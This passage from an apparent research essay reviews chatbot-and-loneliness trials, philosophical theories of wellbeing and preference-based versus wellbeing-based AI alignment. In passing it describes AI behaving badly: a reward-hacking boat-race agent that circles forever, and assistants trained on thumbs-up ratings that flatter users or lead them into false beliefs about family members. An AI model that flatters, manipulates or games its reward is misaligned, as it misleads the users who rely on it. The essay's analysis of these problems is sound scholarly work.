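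Surveys with more than two rounds can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Lonelier people went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more for company went on to become lonelier. But PsyPost reports that with a broader measure of social connection, only the first pattern held, with people who felt disconnected later using chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

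Randomised evidence on companion chatbots is scarcer and less alarming. In a 21-day trial with 183 participants, the companion had no overall effect on their social health (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*). A trial of that size is too small to detect small effects reliably, and three weeks with an assigned chatbot is very different from a relationship that someone has chosen and kept up for years.

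### Evidence of benefit

Some studies find that talking to an AI can make people feel better, at least briefly. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot about emotional topics reported feeling happier than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

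A longer trial was less favourable. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) reports on 296 first-term students who spent two weeks texting another student daily, chatting with an AI designed to be a supportive friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. According to the review, the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Either could have favoured the human partner.

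Chatbots built to improve wellbeing have produced the best results. Flourish is an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, holds short check-ins, suggests research-based coping strategies and sends users a weekly report on their moods. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of the app among American college students at several institutions. The review, apparently referring to the same trial, reports that a wellness-oriented companion improved students' emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not get the app. Heinz and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025) tested a therapy chatbot with people who were already unwell. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among those who used it than among those on a waiting list.

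Kirk and colleagues say that their null result does not cover AI trained for therapy. An AI may improve wellbeing if its developers design it to, and not if they train it to please. But the comparison groups also differ, which could explain the different results. Students without an app and patients on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing, and people who receive a treatment often improve partly because they expect to. The hobby group in Luettgau and colleagues' trial and the cold AI's users in Kirk and colleagues' trial did get an AI to talk to. A trial that randomly gave people either Flourish or an ordinary assistant, and told both groups to expect the same benefit, would help separate the two explanations.

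### What it means when nothing changes in a month

The comparison group matters just as much when a trial finds no effect. Everyone in the four-week trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues used an AI regularly. If all versions had the same good or bad effect, the trials would still find no difference between the groups.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. By then the two-week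 group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which they had not at the end of the break.

Participants were assigned at random, so these effects are probably causal, but the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable. They could earn $80 for staying off AI for two weeks, but less than $6 for one day. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

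If the effect is real, ratings of individual answers could not have revealed it, because the loss comes from the habit of asking ChatGPT and not from any single answer. Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and information, not for company. During the break, some of them asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. Each recipe from ChatGPT may have deserved its thumbs up, but the user got it without talking to a relative.

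The averages in these trials, like those in OpenAI's A/B tests, can hide harm to a few people. If one person in fifty got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error of Kirk and colleagues' trial. Luettgau and colleagues looked for such cases by counting people whose answers crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety. About 6% to 8% got worse by this or a similar standard, with no clear difference between groups. But their participants had a single conversation, and the most serious reports of harm involve vulnerable people who talked to a chatbot for weeks.

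A month may also be too short to change wellbeing much. Loneliness and depression usually depend on circumstances that change slowly, such as a job, a marriage or an illness, and ten minutes a day with an AI is a small part of a person's life. So the trials are fairly strong evidence against large average effects within a few weeks, but weak evidence about effects over several years.

The questionnaires are narrow. The WHO-5, one of the scales in Kirk and colleagues' trial, measures how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days held things that interested them. The four questions on depression and anxiety concern symptoms that most healthy people rarely have, so their scores have little room to improve. Answers also depend on what people use for comparison. Someone used to an AI listener that is never tired or busy might start to rate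 her friends as less supportive, even if they treat her the same as before.

None of these scales measures whether people hold true beliefs, act on their own values or treat others fairly. If a participant stopped speaking to her sister in the second week of a trial and felt calmer as a result, her anxiety score would improve. She might not know for years whether breaking off contact was a mistake, and the trial would not have measured the effect on her sister.

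## Whether what a person prefers is what is good for them

If a woman breaks off contact with her sister and feels calmer, whether she is better off depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth doesn't qualify because it is valuable only as a means to other things.

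Most discussions start from three kinds of theory of wellbeing that Parfit (1984) distinguished in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this division but acknowledges that it is now standard.

### Happiness, fulfilled desires and lists of goods

According to hedonism, the best life for a person is the happiest one. Parfit denies that happiness is a single kind of feeling, since quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no sensation in common. In each case, though, the person wants the experience while having it. Parfit calls the theory built on this idea Preference-Hedonism. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being confused and euphoric. On Preference-Hedonism, the painful state was better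 for him. The only preferences that matter on this theory are those about one's own experiences.

Desire theories also count things a person never experiences. The simplest version counts every desire, and Parfit rejects it with an example. He meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wants her to recover, and never sees her again. She recovers, but he never learns of it. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes his life go better.

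He therefore considers a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, deception is bad for someone who wants not to be deceived, even if they never discover it. An exiled parent who wanted to raise her children well has a worse life if they fail because of her mistakes, even if she never hears about it. If an avalanche kills one of them, that is terrible for the child but not bad for the parent.

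A paid annotator's position resembles the stranger's case. The annotator may sincerely want the woman at the family dinner to get the more thoughtful answer, but because that desire is about someone else's life, fulfilling it does not benefit the annotator according to the Success Theory. Fulfilling it benefits the woman only if the annotator is right about what is good for her.

On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, moral goodness, being a good parent and developing one's abilities. The bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of dignity. A desire theorist may agree with the whole list but explain it differently. On the Success Theory, which is a desire theory, deception is bad for people because they don't want it, whereas on an objective list theory people don't want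 to be deceived because it is bad for them.

### The case for desires

The best argument for desire theories is that a person's good should not be alien to that person. Robert Noggle describes this intuition in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* as the idea that the ends by which we judge how well someone's life goes must not be completely foreign to her own. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that a view denying any such connection would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

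A man could have deep knowledge, loyal friends and a distinguished career, yet care about none of them, even after years of thought. A theory that implies his life is going very well seems to describe a good life for someone else. Desire theories avoid this result, and they easily explain why a year at sea can be wonderful for one person and a waste for another.

But the argument shows only that a person must want something for it to be good for her, not that wanting it is enough. This leaves room for the theory Parfit suggests at the end of his appendix. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, love or rational activity *while* strongly wanting them, and either half alone has little or no value. On this theory, the man who cares about nothing would benefit little or not at all from having knowledge or love, and the same would be true of someone eagerly pursuing a worthless aim,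 who would gain little or nothing from the pursuit.

### Objections from mistakes, addiction and adaptation

People often want things because they are wrong about them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. Someone who holds that people benefit from getting what they actually want can reply that she also wants a happy home, and that the marriage would frustrate this weightier desire. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) attributes this reply to Chris Heathwood. The reply works only if her other desires outweigh the mistaken one.

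Theories that add up fulfilled desires face a different problem. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug and promises you a lifelong supply. Every morning you wake with an intense desire for another dose, and you fulfil it at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If each fulfilled desire adds to your wellbeing in proportion to its strength, the addiction makes your life much better, even though you never wanted to be addicted and always regret it.

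Suppose that the woman wants an AI to reassure her every night that her sister is to blame, and that each of these wishes has a strength of 3. She also wants to be a person who doesn't need this reassurance, with a strength of 100. After 300 nights, the sum is

300 × 3 − 100 = 800

so the nightly habit appears to have done her good. A developer who trains on thumbs-up clicks is doing a similar sum, since each reassuring answer can earn a click and nobody asks about the larger wish.

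Parfit first considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This fails because someone in agony would also prefer not to have the desire for the agony to stop, so the theory would imply that agony is not bad. He prefers to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. In the example, only the wish to need less reassurance counts. But reassurance is pleasant and the drug is not, so a hedonist could count the nightly answers as a benefit.

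Lack of regret is also a poor test of what is good for someone. Parfit considers an evening that he could spend at a party or at home with *King Lear*. He might never regret his choice, whichever he made. If lack of regret proved that an option was best, each option would be better than the other. He suggests comparing how glad he would be with each choice. Similarly, a woman who sent a message an AI wrote and never regretted it might have been much gladder to have written her own.

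Adaptive preferences are desires that people have adjusted to bad conditions. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this unconscious process from deliberately learning to want what one can have. The economist Amartya Sen warned that people in lasting deprivation learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on desire or happiness understates what they lack. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were a particularly deprived group.

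Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in a desert area of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme led them to compare their situation with other people's. If wellbeing were judged by people's actual desires, the women's earlier lack of complaint would mean that they were missing little.

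Adaptation can also be healthy. A pianist who loses the use of a hand may come to love teaching, and it would be odd to dismiss that desire because an injury caused it. A desire theorist needs a way to distinguish her case from that of Nussbaum's villagers. Elster looked at how the desire formed. Nussbaum instead listed central capabilities that every person should have, which means giving up the idea that desires determine what is good for a person.

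The distinction is hard to apply to people who use AI for company. In the month-long British trial, a friendly AI increased people's interest in AI companionship. If an isolated man stops wanting human friends, his ratings of the AI would be high whether he has found something that suits him better or has lowered his expectations to match what he could get.

### Counting only informed desires

Many desire theorists respond by counting only the desires a person would have if better informed. The economist John Harsanyi counted the preferences people would have if they "had all the relevant factual information" and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. The philosopher Richard Brandt considered a desire rational if it survives a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and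 vividly confronts the relevant facts.

On theories such as the Success Theory, a person's wellbeing is close to what she would prefer, on reflection, about her own life. Her decision to keep seeing a sister who makes her miserable, for their mother's sake, is harder to classify. On the Success Theory, it would partly be a preference about her mother's life, and that part would not count toward her own wellbeing.

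Railton saw that an informed person may want different things from an uninformed one. Someone who knew every fact would not want to ask questions, but her ordinary self may need to ask them. He therefore imagined the informed self as an adviser. On this view, as Shemmer (2011) puts it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Similarly, an adviser who knew that the woman's sister was about to apologise might want her to wait.

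Shemmer argues that the adviser can reasonably want me to have only the desires I could rationally come to have, and that these depend on what the adviser could reliably tell me. If nobody could convince the woman that an apology was coming, it would be unclear how she could rationally come to want to wait for it.

Information may also fail to remove strange desires. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who could do important mathematics but prefers, knowing the alternatives, to count blades of grass. On the Success Theory, counting grass could be the better life for him. Someone else might most want to inflict as much pain as possible without getting caught. Parfit notes that Henry Sidgwick, often quoted as a supporter of the informed-desire view, rejected it for this reason. Sidgwick concluded that a person's good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason,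 which requires a judgment about what is worth wanting. Parfit thinks it is inadequate to reply that real people who know the facts do not want such things. The theory is supposed to explain why something is good for a person, and an explanation that fails in imaginary cases is suspect in real ones too.

### Can one adviser compare every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. To say which of several lives would be best for someone, the adviser must know what each is like to live. A description is often not enough, so the adviser needs something like first-hand experience of them all. But some lives, such as Sobel's example of an Amish life, feel the way they do partly because the person living them has never known the alternatives. An adviser who remembered ten other lives could not experience an Amish life that way.

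One could suppose the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next begins, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that so many recovered memories would produce one stable ranking of the lives. The adviser might be overwhelmed, or give too much weight to the life remembered most vividly.

Connie Rosati raised similar doubts in 1995 and also questioned the adviser's authority. People respond to experiences through their personalities, and experiences change personalities, so an adviser who had absorbed many lives might have become someone else. The actual person may not recognise this adviser's judgments as authoritative. Don Loeb made the same complaint about motivation, asking why the wishes of a being so unlike me should settle what is good for me. This objection brings back the worry about alienation, which was the main reason to accept a desire theory.

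Railton's account can answer part of this, because the adviser considers what the actual person should want and does not impose its own tastes on her. Sobel later called that "a step in the right direction". But Railton's account doesn't explain how the adviser compares the lives.

Fumagalli's more practical reply is to drop the requirement of full information. Information comes in degrees, and different choices require different amounts. To decide whether to ring her sister, the woman may need to know only that her sister is ill and what happened after their earlier quarrels. She does not need to know what it is like to be Amish. This seems right for most decisions that people bring to an AI, but less so for whether to have children or leave a religion, because those choices can change what the person values.

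The drawback is that someone has to decide how much information is enough and which facts matter. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who try to remove errors from people's preferences as if everyone had a consistent chooser inside them. There may be no such chooser, so the woman may have no settled preference about her sister for better information to reveal.

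Fumagalli's answer relies partly on a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which doesn't assume an inner chooser. Under this method, one option is unambiguously better for a person if she never picks the other when both are available. If her choice changes with irrelevant features of the situation, it doesn't settle which option is better for her, unless there is evidence that she misunderstood the options. By this standard, a person's rating of an AI answer wouldn't settle which answer is better for her if she would have chosen differently after hearing the answers instead of reading them.

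### Sumner's authentic happiness

L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), gave desires a smaller role and identified wellbeing with authentic happiness. He used "happiness" to mean a person's satisfaction with her life, which includes both how her life feels to her and whether she judges that it is going well. Happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous.

Sumner considered a woman who has lived happily for years with a partner she believes is devoted to her, but who is unfaithful and is using her. While deceived, she says her life is going well. When she finds out, she may decide that those years were a cruel hoax, or she may say that she was happy then and doesn't mind. For Sumner, a fact matters to her wellbeing only if knowing it would change her view of her life, so her own priorities determine how much the deception harmed her. His account therefore doesn't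 rely on the judgment of an adviser who has lived every possible life.

The requirement of autonomy is meant to address adaptive preferences. A person's satisfaction may not be her own if oppression or manipulation has shaped the standards by which she judges her life. But upbringing also shapes how people reflect on their upbringing, and nobody can examine all of their values without relying on some of them. Sumner treated what people say about their own lives as authoritative unless there is a particular reason to doubt it. This rule is sensible, but it helps least with the most thoroughly manipulated people, who may give no sign that anything is wrong.

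The study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude defines distortion partly by whether a value judgment is authentically the user's own, so it needs an account of this kind. Applying Sumner's test would mean asking whether the woman would still stand by her verdict on her sister if she learned how the AI had led her to it. The test works better for judging a life than a single answer, because few answers change anyone's satisfaction with their life as a whole.

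### Preferences as evidence of wellbeing

The philosopher Daniel Hausman concludes that preferences do not constitute wellbeing. He and Michael McPherson pointed out that people often prefer things for reasons other than self-interest, and that false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), they also argued that preferences can be good evidence of what benefits people, just as a high temperature is evidence of an infection.

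Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, follows economists in treating a preference as a total comparative evaluation, covering everything the person considers relevant, including duties and the interests of others. He therefore denies that even informed and rational preferences constitute wellbeing. In *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences*, he also rejects the idea that preferences coincide with judgments of self-interest. For example, a woman who keeps seeing her sister for their mother's sake prefers to do so, all things considered, but need not think it is good for her. If a preference were instead a ranking by expected benefit to oneself, people would by definition prefer what they think is good for them.

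Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists the conditions under which Hausman thinks choices are evidence of wellbeing:

- The person has true beliefs about the available options.
- She is a competent judge of what would be good for her.
- She is choosing for the sake of her own wellbeing.

Each can fail while the others hold. A man may drink poisoned water because he doesn't know it contains arsenic. He may know, but misjudge whether death would be good for him because he is in a fragile state. Or he may know and judge correctly, but drink it to convince the authorities that a city's water is deadly. Hersch's more ordinary examples of the last failure are a smoker who continues out of weakness of will and a mildly hungry person who gives a sandwich to someone starving.

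Checking these conditions seems to require already having a theory of wellbeing. Hausman relies instead on platitudes, for example that enjoyment makes life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch suggests using these platitudes to find the kinds of situation in which people choose well, then trusting their choices in similar situations that no platitude covers. Most people can choose their own lunch, so we can probably trust their choice of school uniform fabric too. A decision about one's family on the night of a humiliation seems closer to the situations in which the platitudes give us reason to be cautious about trusting people's choices.

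Hersch objects that the same reasoning supports other measures equally well, including surveys of life satisfaction. When measures disagree, Hausman's account gives no reason to trust choices over the others. In the British trial, people's ratings of the friendly AI disagreed with their answers about emotional health. Hausman could answer that we still need to check in each case whether the conditions for each measure are met. People usually know whether they have felt lonely, but when they rate how engaging an AI was, they aren't being asked about their wellbeing. This is a reason to trust the questionnaire about loneliness, but not about whether a piece of advice was sound.

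Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson's strategy of treating preferences as evidence of wellbeing is still incomplete. Even if preferences are some evidence of wellbeing, they may not be reliable enough to base decisions on.

### The conditions applied to a paid annotator

A paid annotator comparing two answers to the woman has read both, and so has true beliefs about the options in a narrow sense. But the woman's wellbeing depends on what would happen if she broke off contact or waited, and the annotator doesn't know that the sister is ill or looks after the children. A longer message could supply some of this information, and fact-checking could correct some errors, so the condition can be partly met.

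How competently people judge depends on their training and on the question, as the ratings of endorsement showed. Hausman's condition also concerns how competently people judge their *own* good, which they learn to do by living with the results of their choices. Annotators almost never learn what happened after an answer, so practice may make them faster and more consistent without making them better at judging what helps.

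By design, annotation doesn't meet the requirement that people choose for their own benefit. An annotator who picks answer B might be trying to help the woman, follow the guidelines or finish the batch. However skilled and conscientious the annotator is, none of these aims is to benefit from the answer itself. If the choice is evidence of anyone's wellbeing in Hausman's sense, it is evidence of the annotator's. For instance, it may show that choosing B was the easiest way to satisfy the employer. Asking annotators to imagine that they wrote the message doesn't solve this, because they still have nothing at stake in the quarrel.

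Hausman's reason for trusting preferences therefore does not extend to annotators. Their judgments may still be useful as expert opinion, like a doctor's view of what would help a patient. But people trust doctors because doctors are trained and because medicine has compared treatments with outcomes. Annotators would need a similar record, and a generic question such as "which answer is better?" isn't about the user's wellbeing. *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (Hausman 2012) argues that where preferences are not good evidence of welfare, there is little reason to satisfy them. A developer may have other reasons to use annotators' preferences, such as learning which answers people find clear.

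### The conditions applied to a user's thumbs up

The woman herself comes closer to meeting the conditions, since she knows about the illness and the childcare. But she usually sees only one answer, so she has no belief about what a better one would have contained, and she rates it before she has seen its effects. The answer can also make her fail the condition that her beliefs be true. If an AI wrongly persuades her that her sister envies her, her thumbs up depends on a false belief that came from the answer she is rating. Economists rarely face this problem when they study choices between goods such as apples and pears, because a pear does not change what the buyer believes about apples.

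How well she can judge an answer depends on the subject and on when she is asked. She can tell whether an explanation of a tax form was useful to her. She is less able to judge advice about the next ten years with her sister on the night of the dinner, when she is hurt and angry. Her view may also change with experience, as ratings of the friendly AI did in the British trial.

A user who clicks thumbs up may not be doing it for her own benefit. The click gets her almost nothing, since she already has the answer. She may click out of politeness or because she wants the model to keep its tone. Alternatively, she may have asked for her own sake and be reporting that the answer satisfied her. That reading often seems fair, but not when she asks whether she owes her sister an apology. She may then want to do the right thing even if it leaves her worse off, and her thumbs up may mean that the AI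 helped her see what she ought to do. Her rating would be poor evidence of her wellbeing, even though she did nothing wrong in giving it.

When a user compares two answers and continues with the one she prefers, she has more at stake and can see an alternative. Returning to ChatGPT every day is an even weightier choice because she spends her own time on it, but it can still be bad for her, as a smoker's choice of another cigarette is.

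### What would count as a gap on each theory

Suppose the woman gives a high rating to an answer that says her sister mocks her out of envy and advises her to break off contact. The table shows what would make this answer worse for her than the more cautious one.

| Theory | The rating and her wellbeing come apart if | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Her later experiences are worse than they would have been, for example because she is lonelier | Repeated questions about mood and loneliness, in a randomised comparison |
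| Desire satisfaction (Success Theory, global version) | The answer sets back what she wants for her life as a whole, even if she never finds out | Her own aims, compared with what happened |
| Informed desire | With the relevant facts in view, she would want herself to follow the cautious answer | Asking her again with more information or after the consequences |
| Authentic happiness | Her contentment depends on a falsehood she would mind, or on manipulated values | Telling her what was hidden and asking how she sees her life |
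| Objective list | She has less knowledge, friendship or some other good, whether or not she minds | Checking whether her beliefs are true and what she has lost |

If she sends a cruel message, regrets it and spends a lonely year, every theory in the table will almost certainly count the answer as bad for her. The theories disagree if the story about envy is false but she never finds out, makes new friends and is as happy as she would have been with her sister. On hedonism, she has lost nothing. On the Success Theory, she is worse off if she wanted to know the truth about her family. On an objective list that includes knowledge, she is worse off in that respect whether or not she wanted to know.

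The month-long trials therefore mainly provide evidence about wellbeing as hedonists define it and about people's satisfaction with their lives. Anthropic searched for false beliefs, which are bad in themselves on many objective lists, but did not measure how the users felt afterwards.

The theories also differ on whether users lose anything by handing over their decisions. Consider a woman who lets an AI settle every quarrel with her family, is happy with the results, and would choose the same arrangement again if she knew all the facts. Under hedonism and informed-desire theories, she has lost nothing. But Parfit's list of possible goods includes developing one's abilities. If that really is good for her, she has given up something valuable each time, and her thumbs up would not show it.

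## Preference-based and wellbeing-based accounts of AI alignment

AI developers have to choose what their assistants should aim at, even if philosophers never agree on what wellbeing is. This choice is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Some people want assistants to serve people's preferences. Critics of this view think preferences are at best evidence of something that matters more, such as people's wellbeing or the standards a good adviser would meet.

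### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with. To see how they differ, suppose that a user named Nina broke up with her boyfriend last week. She tells an assistant that he twice read her messages without asking and shouted at her when she came home late. Then she writes, "Please confirm that he was abusive." The incidents could be part of a pattern of control that she hasn't fully described, or the worst moments of an unhappy relationship that was not abusive.

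| Target | What the assistant does | In Nina's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | It confirms that he was abusive |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by the request | It works out whether she wants a verdict, comfort or reassurance about leaving |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | It gives the kind of answer she has rated highly before |
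| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It gives the answer she would want if she knew how controlling behaviour develops and how he saw the same events |
| Interests or wellbeing | What is objectively best for her | It gives the answer most likely to keep her safe and help her recover |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Depending on the values, it might help her while staying honest and being fair to him |

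The simplest approach is to align AI with people's instructions, but Gabriel notes that AI researchers broadly agree they don't want AI to follow instructions extremely literally. King Midas suffered because he got exactly what he asked for. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI that had learned to maximise its score kept circling and never finished the race.

An assistant that follows intentions avoids such mistakes because it understands what people leave unsaid. But intentions can be misinformed or harmful. If Nina wants the confirmation to post online and ruin his reputation, the assistant shouldn't help her, even if it understands her intention perfectly. An AI that acts quickly may also face choices that nobody has formed an intention about.

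Revealed preferences are practical to use because the data are available, an AI can respond to them in real time, and economists have studied them for decades. However, many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and everyday choices reveal little about rare situations such as emergencies. Gabriel also doubts that choices have much authority, because people choose things that harm them, want to control or hurt others, and adapt to bad conditions. Such adaptation could mislead an assistant. If Nina's boyfriend did abuse her, she may have learned to expect little from a partner, and might give her highest rating to an answer that excuses him.

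Informed preferences are free of errors that come from ignorance or poor reasoning. But the developer has to use judgment to correct the preferences people actually show. Like Parfit, Gabriel notes that a well-informed person may still want to hurt someone.

He is more favourable to wellbeing as a target. People disagree less about its main elements, such as health, security, relationships and autonomy, than about what it is rational to want. An AI with this target would not help people harm themselves. If it counted everyone's interests, it would also be less likely to harm others. His main objection is that people are not always entitled to what is in their interest, as when someone would benefit from theft. Believing that her boyfriend was abusive might help Nina stay away from him and recover sooner, even if the belief were false and unfair to him.

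People may agree about wellbeing less than they seem to. Two people can both value security and relationships but disagree about whether someone should give another person a second chance. Gabriel sees this problem in published codes of AI ethics, which use the same words, such as "fairness", even though their writers disagree about what those words require.

Gabriel prefers values as the target for alignment because they can combine the other targets. An assistant could follow a user's wishes within limits that protect other people, and take account of justice, rights and animals. But someone still has to choose the values. Gabriel argues that even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone who reasonably disagrees, and building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles. Developers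 could start from human rights, which have support in many cultures, combine people's views by a fair voting rule, or ask what principles people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society.

The veil gives some guidance in Nina's case. People who didn't know whether they would be Nina or her former boyfriend would probably want an assistant that takes reports of abuse seriously but doesn't invent facts about someone it has never heard from.

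### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist" and divide it into four theses, all of which they reject.

The first thesis is that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such models leave out people's biases. They also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and from values such as honesty and kindness. A record that Nina preferred one answer doesn't include her reasons, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a new situation.

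Some values may not fit on a single scale either. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy and facing a severe risk of poverty, or emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. One can test for this by slightly improving one option, such as by adding a small sum of money to emigration. If the original options had equal utility, the improved one would have more, and she would prefer it. If she still prefers neither, no utility function describes her preferences.

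The second thesis is that rational agents, including advanced AI systems, maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Defenders argue that agents who don't do this can be exploited. An agent that holds A and has no preference between A and B might swap A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A, ending up worse off than it began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the agent can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. So a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences. Expected utility theory also covers only how well people pursue their aims, not whether an aim such as revenge on a former boyfriend is worth having.

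The third thesis is that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. But Nina's preferences may be different next month, or when she is with friends. If they change because she has learned more, the assistant can follow her better-informed preferences. But people also drift, adapt to their circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are correct by default. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which builds on this critique, current training methods still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even within frameworks meant to allow for diverse values.

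*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while they talk to an AI. If so, an assistant may have shaped what its users want, and their satisfaction doesn't prove that it respects them. In the British trial, using a friendly AI for a month had this kind of effect, making people more interested in AI companionship.

The fourth thesis extends the third to many people, and requires an AI to satisfy their combined preferences. Its best support is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Assume that each person's preferences meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, that the AI's do too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Assume also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility for any outcome x must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

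U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights or how to compare one person's utility with another's. Suppose that calling the boyfriend abusive raises Nina's utility by 1 unit, does the same for a friend who agrees with her, and lowers his by 3. The answer would win a vote two to one, but with equal weights the sum is −1. The claim that his loss is three times Nina's gain needs a justification, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility theory alone can't provide one.

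Ordinary RLHF does not add up the strength of people's preferences. The paper cites a proof that it is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that uses only how people rank the options. If most annotators don't notice a demeaning remark about a minority, the few who do can be outvoted, even though they probably know more about the harm. The paper also warns that a single AI that optimised everyone's preferences would concentrate immense power, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial one.

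### Norms for the role of an assistant

In place of preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet standards that fit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. They suggest that a good assistant

- doesn't assume that it knows what a person prefers, or that her preferences in one situation carry over to another;
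- doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, but helps her make an informed one;
- respects the values behind her requests and lets them change without manipulating her;
- respects other people, which may mean dissuading someone who wants to do harm out of anger.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it is helpful or harmless, rather than report their own preferences as users. On this view, RLHF already trains assistants to meet norms, and its developers have misdescribed it. This answers the objection that annotators aren't choosing for their own benefit, since they don't need a personal stake to judge whether an answer meets a norm. But they do need to be competent judges of that norm, and lay raters were poor judges of endorsement.

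The question put to annotators also has to state the standard they should use to judge responses. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) points out that "which response is better?" covers accuracy, tone, brevity, safety and many other qualities, and that their importance depends on who is asking and why.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected should negotiate the norms, and that each should be able to accept the reasons for them. This would give Nina's former boyfriend a say, which ratings don't. He could reasonably reject a rule that lets assistants declare absent people abusive on one person's word, while Nina could reasonably object if the rule bars assistants from ever calling a partner's behaviour abusive.

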